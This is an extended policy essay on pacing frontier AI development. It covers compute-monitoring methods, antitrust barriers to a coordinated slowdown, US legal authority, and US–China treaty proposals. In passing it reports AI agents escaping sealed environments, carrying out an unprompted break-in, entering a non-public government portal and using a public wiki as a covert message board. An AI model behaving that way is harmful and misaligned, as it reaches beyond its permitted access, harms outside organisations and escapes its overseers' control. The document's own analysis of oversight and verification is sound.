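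The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site that monitored 100,000 chips separately would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips or watch only a sample. The method also depends on a reference recording of permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss forbidden training without giving any sign that it has failed.

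Kimpson's test suits a site where all training is forbidden. Checks of this kind could support a pause on training, but Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying mainly on them. Checking that training stays within a limit is harder, but would allow some training to continue. A percentage cap on capability research is harder still to check, because an inspector has to distinguish permitted experiments from restricted ones, and both may involve training. Two countries that wanted to slow down gradually would therefore need the least mature tools.

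### Keeping records that neither side can alter

Governments and companies won't let a rival's inspectors read their model weights or their customers' conversations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way to keep the evidence private until someone needs to check it:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between the chips.
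2. The operator stores the data and gives the verifier only signed hashes, which would reveal any later change.
3. The verifier later picks some records at random and asks the operator to produce them.
4. The operator enters those records into a secure computer that both sides have agreed to rely on, and it releases only an answer in a fixed format.

The operator has to commit to the record before learning which parts the verifier will choose, so rewriting it afterwards would be risky. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the recording stage for all data entering and leaving a group of chips. Somebody must still work out from the fingerprints whether the operator broke a rule.

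Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. They might be useful during a waiting period, when a company could prove that its research agents were running on an approved older model. But the proofs give no information about chips that don't produce them, so auditors would still need a full inventory of chips.

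Meters inside the chips could give the most detailed record of how they are used. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Counted from April 2026, when his paper appeared, that puts widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and any agreement before then would have to rely on inspectors and on devices that technicians can attach to existing chips.

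Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, even if a determined government could still break it. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but inspectors can see when it has been broken. Revealing tampering is a more realistic goal than making an unbreakable chip, provided that inspectors visit often enough to find the damage in time to respond.

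*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimated that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a jointly checked data centre to analyse the evidence in private. More than a year later, the main components have not moved beyond designs and laboratory tests.

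Limits on research itself would be especially hard to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using AI classifiers to read all model inputs and outputs at a monitored site, and reviewing developers' training data. These checks would be very intrusive and would cover only the monitored chips. Researchers at a small secret site could still discover better methods, but they would struggle to apply them at frontier scale because inspectors would probably know about the largest groups of chips.

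### The plan for a verification consortium

IFP recommends that CAISI set up an AI Verification Consortium and lead it jointly with the AI industry. The consortium would decide what governments and companies need to be able to verify, and by when, and would pay technical teams to develop the tools. No organisation has that job now. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. A one-day workshop in May attracted more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but it covered the wider question of how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

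Equipment is a large part of the problem. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack can cost more than $3 million. A good cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. University laboratories can't afford that, and AI companies have little reason to let outsiders damage their machines. The consortium would arrange shared testbeds, partly with donated hardware, where teams could try to tamper with or break monitoring devices.

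It would also offer small prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as identifying the type of work from power readings. In a larger contest, each team would run real AI work on its own cluster of less than one megawatt and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win money for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had done so. The contest is probably the most valuable part of the plan, because rival teams with money at stake would look for disguises that the designers had not considered. Kimpson tested his monitor against five disguises that he had chosen himself.

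One megawatt supports about 1,000 H100s by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, so even a successful contest would leave doubts about sites hundreds of times larger. IFP therefore wants the consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre to test whether the separate devices work together on frontier models at an acceptable cost. Intelligence agency experts would try to defeat its safeguards. IFP also asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop complete prototypes. DARPA's forerunner did similar work in Project Vela, which developed ways to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty.

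People can support this programme without favouring a slowdown, because several of the tools would also help enforce export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends starting with export controls so that governments can test the methods on a narrower problem before a broader agreement depends on them.

The programme could easily finish after governments need an agreement. In case it does, IFP wants US intelligence agencies to learn where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and what they use them for. The agencies would draw on satellite images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of the chip trade. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find such intelligence hard to verify. A government that accused another of exceeding a limit might have to reveal its sources or ask everyone else to take its word.

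## Competition, antitrust law and who could order a slowdown in the United States

Any of the leading AI companies could slow down now without permission, but they keep going mainly because they are competing with one another. Felstead (2026) adds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that the world is safer if it stays ahead.

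### A game between two companies

Suppose companies A and B must each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each scores 0. Each company that races adds danger, which takes 3 points from both. A company that falls behind loses another 6. The table gives A's score for two possible values of getting ahead.

| | A slows | A races, if a lead is worth 5 | A races, if a lead is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
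| B slows | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| B races | −9 | −6 | −6 |

If a lead is worth 5 points, A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and score −6, though both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down.

If a lead is worth only 1 point, A wants to race only when B does. Once both have slowed down, neither gains by racing again, so they have a coordination problem. With these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is at least 60% likely to do the same. Verification can give A that confidence, but this is harder with more rivals. If A would fall behind when even one of four rivals kept racing, and A gives each an independent 85% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is only 52%.

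In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if cheating has consequences. A penalty of more than 3 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice in every case in the table. Rivals could also punish a cheater by racing too once they caught it. That threat is weak if a few months of secret research could give the cheater a permanent lead, as people fear recursive self-improvement could.

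Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but their own statements suggest something closer to a coordination problem. In a June essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such statements are weak evidence of a coordination problem, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would slow down.

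The companies' actions are more informative. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July break-in, and some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* It paused again in September after its agents escaped another sealed environment. Anthropic later delayed a training run by six weeks. So companies will accept short delays on their own when the danger seems worse than falling a little behind.

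Nobody has offered to slow down alone for a year, and Anthropic dropped its promise of unilateral pauses in February. Investors add to the pressure against slowing down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record public offerings when their leaders called for restraint. A long slowdown now looks like a coordination problem, but it could become a prisoner's dilemma as AI takes over more research and a lead becomes more valuable. Verification might be enough to start a slowdown, but sustaining it would probably require penalties.

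### Why rivals may write standards but not agree to slow down

An agreement between AI companies to slow training would be legally risky in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They usually treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification for it. Companies that agreed to pause would be agreeing to develop and release less than they otherwise would, so a court could treat the pause as illegal per se.

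Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But the Justice Department has treated delayed innovation as an antitrust harm. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they accepted a court order to stop.

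Antitrust law is more lenient toward standards, because they can help products work together and help customers compare them. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must apply the rule of reason to a standards body's work. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of that work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not the usual triple damages. To qualify, the body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus.

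The 2004 Act protects the standards body but not the companies that take part in it, and it doesn't cover price-fixing or dividing up a market. Companies can also misuse standards to keep rivals out. For example, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court refused to shield them from liability in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

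Rival AI companies could probably write a common test for hacking ability at fairly low antitrust risk. If they agreed not to train larger models before 2028, calling the agreement a standard would not protect them, because a court would look at its effect. Hassabis's proposed standards body could run tests under existing law, but it would need authority from Congress to safely coordinate a slowdown.

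Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. The table combines Felstead's judgments with the treatment of shared standards.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
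|---|---|---|
| One company slows down by itself | Low | It has made no agreement with a rival |
| Rivals write a common test, and each decides how to respond | Fairly low | Courts usually apply the rule of reason |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test can stop another's work |
| Rivals agree to pause, wait or cap their research compute | High | They have agreed to limit output |
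| A statute orders every company to slow down | Low | The companies are obeying the law |

Effective agreements are the most vulnerable to antitrust suits. A pause is more likely to hold if companies make firm commitments, notify each other, allow verification and punish defectors, but a plaintiff could use each of these features to prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

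### The lawsuit and the officials' reaction

Subscribers sued six days after the company heads endorsed a slower pace. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that four paying customers, who want to represent subscribers nationwide, allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so made AI subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint traces the coordination to the employees' July statement. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to rivals choosing "collective restraint" instead.

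On the public facts, the case looks weak. Praising Amodei's essay on the same day falls well short of an agreement on what each company will do, and the July statement asked for government action, which antitrust law generally permits. But even a weak case can deter companies, because their lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials approve of the slowdown.

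Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Both positions are reasonable, because a company can admit outside evaluators or delay its own model without a waiver but needs one before it promises a rival that it will do less research.

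The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the regulation would protect established companies from challengers. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

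Officials already treated fast releases as a sign of healthy competition, so by their measure a successful slowdown would look like a loss of competition. In March, Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council called it "a blessing" that the frontier companies overtook each other on benchmarks every week (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). In August, Ferguson pointed to nearly weekly releases (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)).

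New guidance from the antitrust agencies could reassure companies a little. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them (Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026)). But guidance describes only how federal officials intend to enforce the law, so it wouldn't have stopped the September lawsuit.

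### An exemption for agreements to delay

Congress could protect the companies by passing a law. Members of both parties introduced a bill to do this on 23 July, two months before the lawsuit. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow companies to agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training, use or release of AI in order to reduce certain security risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes the other dangers likely. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began, but would not need its approval.

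If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing those risks, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. That could be hard to prove for a compute cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, about 70% of the compute freed by the cap goes to serving customers, so a plaintiff could argue that the companies agreed to the cap to raise revenue. A joint waiting period would be easier to defend because it frees no compute to sell.

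The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts among the conduct that would stay illegal under the bill. In the Senate text, however, the clause excluding them applies only to sharing information and assistance, so for joint delays the protection against abuse comes from the exclusive-purpose test. The notices would also be secret, so customers might never learn that companies had agreed to delay a model, although the Justice Department could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the overall risk.

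Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* defends the bill by comparing it to a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyberattacks. The article comes from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. It reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have avoided even discussing how to counter foreign companies that copy their models, for fear of antitrust law. The 2015 law passed 20 months after the agencies issued guidance. Google supports the AI bill, and the House version went to the Judiciary Committee with nine sponsors from both parties.

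The government could also use section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. To use it for a slowdown, they would have to argue that slowing AI research served national defence, and the attorney general would have to find that no less anticompetitive agreement could achieve the same purpose. Informal encouragement from officials would not protect companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not rely on the tacit approval of officials whom Congress had not authorised to give it.

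### What officials could order under existing law

A government order would avoid the need for an agreement, but officials need a statute that authorizes it, and none of the existing powers is well suited to this. The AI Futures Project believes the federal government could require pacing with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on its proposal replied that Congress has never passed a law expressly dealing with how AI companies divide their compute, how they train frontier models or how capable those models may become.

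| Source of power | What officials might do | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict foreign access to a model | American staff could keep using it to build the next one |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information, or direct the supply of goods for national defence | Congress designed it to secure supplies, not to slow research |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Block transactions with a foreign interest during an emergency | An American company's training may involve no foreign interest |
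| FTC Act | Act against unfair or deceptive practices | It deals with harm to consumers, not the speed of research |

The power to demand information is the most promising. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require reports on very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government might use the same power to collect reports on how companies divide their compute, though a company could challenge that in court. An order limiting the research itself would be much harder to defend. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, so judges may be sceptical of other new uses of old emergency powers.

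The FTC could have a minor role. A company that publicly promised to wait 14 days before using a new model and secretly broke that promise might be guilty of deception, but the FTC could not order it to wait 60 days. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Oversight Hearing*, Ferguson has said the commission is not a "general AI regulator" without authorisation from Congress. On 30 September, Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported that the commission had opened a consumer-protection investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

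A binding cap, waiting period or safety gate therefore almost certainly needs a new law. The same reader estimated that such a law would take four to six years, including the time to pass it, fund an agency, write detailed rules and survive lawsuits. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. The longer estimate assumes that an agency would have to write the rule. Congress could instead put a 60-day wait or a 15% cap in the statute, with a starting date, and leave an agency to settle details such as how to count chip-hours. A safety gate would take longer because an agency would first need staff who can judge safety.

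Several of the federal bills of 2026 touch on frontier AI, but they mostly leave pace alone.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on the pace of American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Protect some agreements to delay AI | Allows a slowdown but doesn't require one |
| June draft framework | Set disclosure duties, license auditors and override state laws for three years | None directly |
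| Lieu and Obernolte's bill | Put CAISI on a legal footing and adopt other recommendations of a House task force | None directly |
| AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills | Restrict or track exports of advanced chips | None directly; they aim to limit foreign developers |

None of these bills would make an American company slow down. On social media, President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". A mandatory pace would require him to change his mind or two thirds of both houses to override his veto.

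### Controlling releases without a law

The administration has nevertheless restricted particular models. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that officials worried about the model's hacking abilities, and also that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both the government and more customers. The officials had no specific authority to block the model and no published threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, though this would have worsened its relationship with the government. Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

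In June the administration went further and used export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable for 18 days, according to Just Security. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at first, at the government's request. These episodes show that officials can act within days when a model frightens them, without waiting years for a rule. But a future administration could use the same pressure for political ends.

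The interventions limited who could use a model. They did not limit how quickly a company could build the next one, or stop Anthropic's or OpenAI's researchers from using the restricted models in the meantime. To slow research by the same informal means, officials would have to ask companies to leave chips unused or to keep their own researchers from using a model, and would struggle to tell from outside whether a company had complied.

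Competition also limits how much the companies will do voluntarily. A June executive order asks them to let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Just Security points out that several companies might be willing to allow a longer review, but each would fear losing customers if it did so alone, and an agreement among them could break antitrust law.

### State laws and liability

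As long as Congress has not acted, states could try to set the pace of training themselves. California would have particular influence because several frontier companies are based there. But companies could move some training elsewhere, and would probably argue that the Constitution bars one state from regulating research across the country. A federal law could also override, or preempt, state rules.

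Supporters of preemption want one national rule instead of many conflicting ones. According to Transformer, the Trump administration's Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and threatens American leadership in AI. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, withdrew his support from Jay Obernolte's planned federal bill because he thought its safety standards were too weak to justify preempting the states.

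Amodei, who publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier AI but would accept national rules on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. The breadth and length of preemption matter a great deal for pace. A three-year ban on state laws that covered training limits and began in early 2027 would last until 2030, well past OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. If the same law set no federal limit, no American government could enforce one during that period without another act of Congress.

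The dispute over liability is about who pays when an AI model causes harm. Amodei wants developers to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Some opponents of regulation would hold users responsible instead. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal argued that people would then be free to use a powerful tool as they liked and would answer for the results. Holding users responsible works poorly for the July break-in, because no user told the agents to attack anyone.

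Liability encourages a company to delay when it expects to save more in damages than it loses in business. It rewards careful testing and doesn't require officials to decide how fast research should go. But a company can't pay damages larger than its assets, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability is necessary but not enough.

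### The case against a regulator

David Sacks objects to giving any agency this job. He called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. In August he argued that models would wait for testing and approval while China went ahead without the same constraints. In Sacks's view, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize". He also accuses Amodei of using fear to win rules that Anthropic can afford and smaller rivals can't.

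Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post shortly before Sacks used the DMV line. He wrote that regulation can either entrench big companies or restrain them, depending on the rules. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Kahn agrees with Amodei on this point and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

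The objections apply to some policies more than others. A queue is a danger when an agency has to approve each model, as under a safety gate, but not under a compute cap or a fixed waiting period. A cap that applied only to the largest users of compute would also exempt small companies. The charge of capture is strongest against a private agreement with an antitrust exemption, because the leading companies would choose their own limits and could use them to protect their position. A statute that imposed the limits on them would not need the exemption.

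Amodei's reply answers the objection about centralised power less well. Any government able to stop a training run could use that power against a company it disliked, and the informal restrictions of 2026 make this a reasonable worry. A fixed limit leaves less room for bias than a safety case does, but officials would still control the inspections and the penalties.

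## Agreements between states, and the question of China

If the United States slows its AI companies, China might take the lead. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown for this reason. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* quotes him as saying that the US is ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei called for a slower pace, but warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

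If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could catch up just by continuing their work, even if the two countries are not in a race. Some writers doubt that they are. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and argues that the idea may misrepresent what China is trying to do.

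### How long would an American lead last?

In August the AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much Chinese progress depends on American work. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and use methods that American researchers discovered, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

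Suppose the American lead is worth six months of progress at full speed. If Chinese companies would need a year to close it after an American halt, they must be moving at half speed. The table compares a halt with a slowdown to 55% of full speed, the earlier toy estimate for a 20% compute cap.

| Speed of Chinese companies | How long the lead lasts if the US halts | How long it lasts if the US slows to 55% | Delay gained by then at 55% |
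|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 24 months | 11 months |
| 70% | 9 months | 40 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 12 months | Indefinitely | No limit |

If Chinese companies keep going at full speed, the US can delay by only six months before they catch up, whether it halts or slows down. Any longer delay requires China to slow down too, whether because it has less American work to copy, lacks chips or agrees to slow down. Chinese companies would probably go faster during a partial American slowdown than during a halt, since they would still have some new American work to copy.

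China could erase American companies' lead by stealing their models, however fast the companies go. The AI Futures Project thinks their security is far from good enough to keep out a determined government, so a company that raced to build a very capable model might soon lose it to China. A slower company that used the extra time to protect its models could end up with a larger lead. This argument works only if companies use the time for security, as Anthropic said it would during its six-week delay.

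### Forethought's case that the US can afford it

The most detailed reply to the China objection is Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks how much pacing would harm US national security. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example under a compute cap, while companies continue to deploy AI. Parrack concludes that the harm would be tolerable because the main US advantage is a lead of several years in compute, rather than a lead of a few months in research.

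Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, a little over six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one and growing.

More compute makes research faster, but not proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speedup is roughly the square root of the compute ratio, as in the earlier toy calculation with *p* at 0.5. On these figures, the American company could match its rival's research speed with two sevenths of its compute. With four sevenths, it would have twice the rival's compute and move about 1.4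 times as fast, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers.

The compute advantage would also matter if Chinese models became as good as American ones. The US could run about nine times as many copies, in companies or in the armed forces, and put several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. If the US had 9 units of compute to China's 1, and each used 0.5 units for research, the US would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

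Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow companies down, because racing leads to accidents that delay them. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Its agents got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia and used a German software wiki as a message board, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of such misbehaviour. But a company at 55% speed loses more than five months of progress a year. Accidents would have to delay a racing company by at least that much for a cap this strict not to slow it overall. A mild slowdown could more plausibly save as much time as it loses.

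One objection Parrack considers to the compute argument is that China might pool its compute when the US can't. Four Chinese companies the size of Parrack's example would together have more compute than the leading American company, while antitrust law makes it hard for American rivals to combine theirs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one laboratory enough chips. According to the paper, China had enough to match the largest American training runs when those used about 100,000 chips, and could perhaps match runs of 300,000 to 500,000. But it projects that by 2030 a single frontier model will need millions, so pooling will probably help China less as training runs grow.

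Another objection is that American export controls might fail. If smuggling and Chinese chip-making reduced the national ratio from nine to three, and the gap between companies shrank in proportion, the American company's research would be only about 8% faster than its rival's, and it could hardly slow down without falling behind. This objection weakens the argument the most of the three, because smugglers already evade the controls on a large scale.

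The last objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project replies that the US can speed up again if China is about to overtake it. This would be easier under a compute cap than after a long shutdown, because the companies would still have their chips and staff. But officials would need to know how good China's unreleased models were, and they might find out too late.

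The China objection is much weaker against most safety standards than against a pace limit. A ten-day test uses up little of a lead of several months. The objection becomes equally serious only when companies can't meet a standard and have to stop.

### Plan A: a slowdown run by both countries

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed Plan A, an agreement between the US and China. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

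Plan A would prohibit a rapid intelligence explosion driven by automated research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that companies would train models under a shared ceiling on capability. Both countries would raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, then pause when models were about as capable as the best human experts. Researchers would use those models to work out how to align more powerful ones, and the pause could last as long as that took.

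Each government would regulate its own companies and could check on the other government. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could inspect them. Companies would also publish their research, including their training methods, though customers' conversations would stay private. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

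An agreement could be designed so that a country that broke it would lose the computing power it had built since signing. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or both could build their new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. In Kokotajlo's example, the US builds in Mongolia and China in Canada. The aim is to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal, so that neither can race with the extra chips.

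Forethought points out that this mechanism matters most to people who are fairly optimistic about AI. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, speeding it up can hardly increase the danger. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, a failed deal that left huge numbers of new chips in place could create a new danger. The optimist's case for Plan A therefore depends heavily on the kill switches working during a crisis, when each government would have a strong reason to disable the other's.

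Plan A can't last forever either. Astral Codex Ten notes that the New START nuclear treaty broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden projects would also make progress, and better methods would eventually let people train dangerous models on university equipment. The two countries would therefore have to solve alignment within a decade or two.

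The politics may be harder than the engineering. According to Astral Codex Ten, China might agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the concessions most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment. The objection is strong, and better verification doesn't answer it, because each side could be certain the other was complying and still dislike the terms.

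The AI Futures Project itself thinks Plan A, or something like it, has only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### A treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, drafted a much stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that learning how could take decades, so their treaty would have no expiry date. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train much more capable ones.

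The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
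| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit set by Scher and colleagues. They set the limit this low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared site under continuous monitoring. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Smaller groups would go unmonitored but would be of little use for forbidden training. At a realistic rate, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, but two years to reach 10²⁴.

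Limits on compute alone would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a developer at the limit could train a model that would previously have needed 27 times as much compute. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue.

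To check this, inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to follow. But inspectors could easily miss a few people looking for an entirely new approach to AI, who might need only ordinary computers.

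Under the treaty, governments would normally respond to a breach first with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including hacking, seizing chips or bombing a data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Nuclear powers might well retaliate regardless of the treaty, so the threat would be most credible against weaker countries. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips first.

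A gap in the draft's procedures would also let either the US or China block a surprise inspection of its own sites. The two countries would at first be the only members of the council that runs the treaty, and the council needs consensus to order such an inspection or find that a member has broken the rules. The other country would still have its inspectors at declared sites and its intelligence services, but if they found something suspicious elsewhere, it would have few options between complaining and acting alone.

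AI progress since 2025 has created another difficulty. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to do much to advance AI research. They warned that once models could automate much of that research, a treaty would need more intrusive checks on how people used existing models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that companies have reached or are close to that point, so a treaty signed now would probably need those checks from the start.

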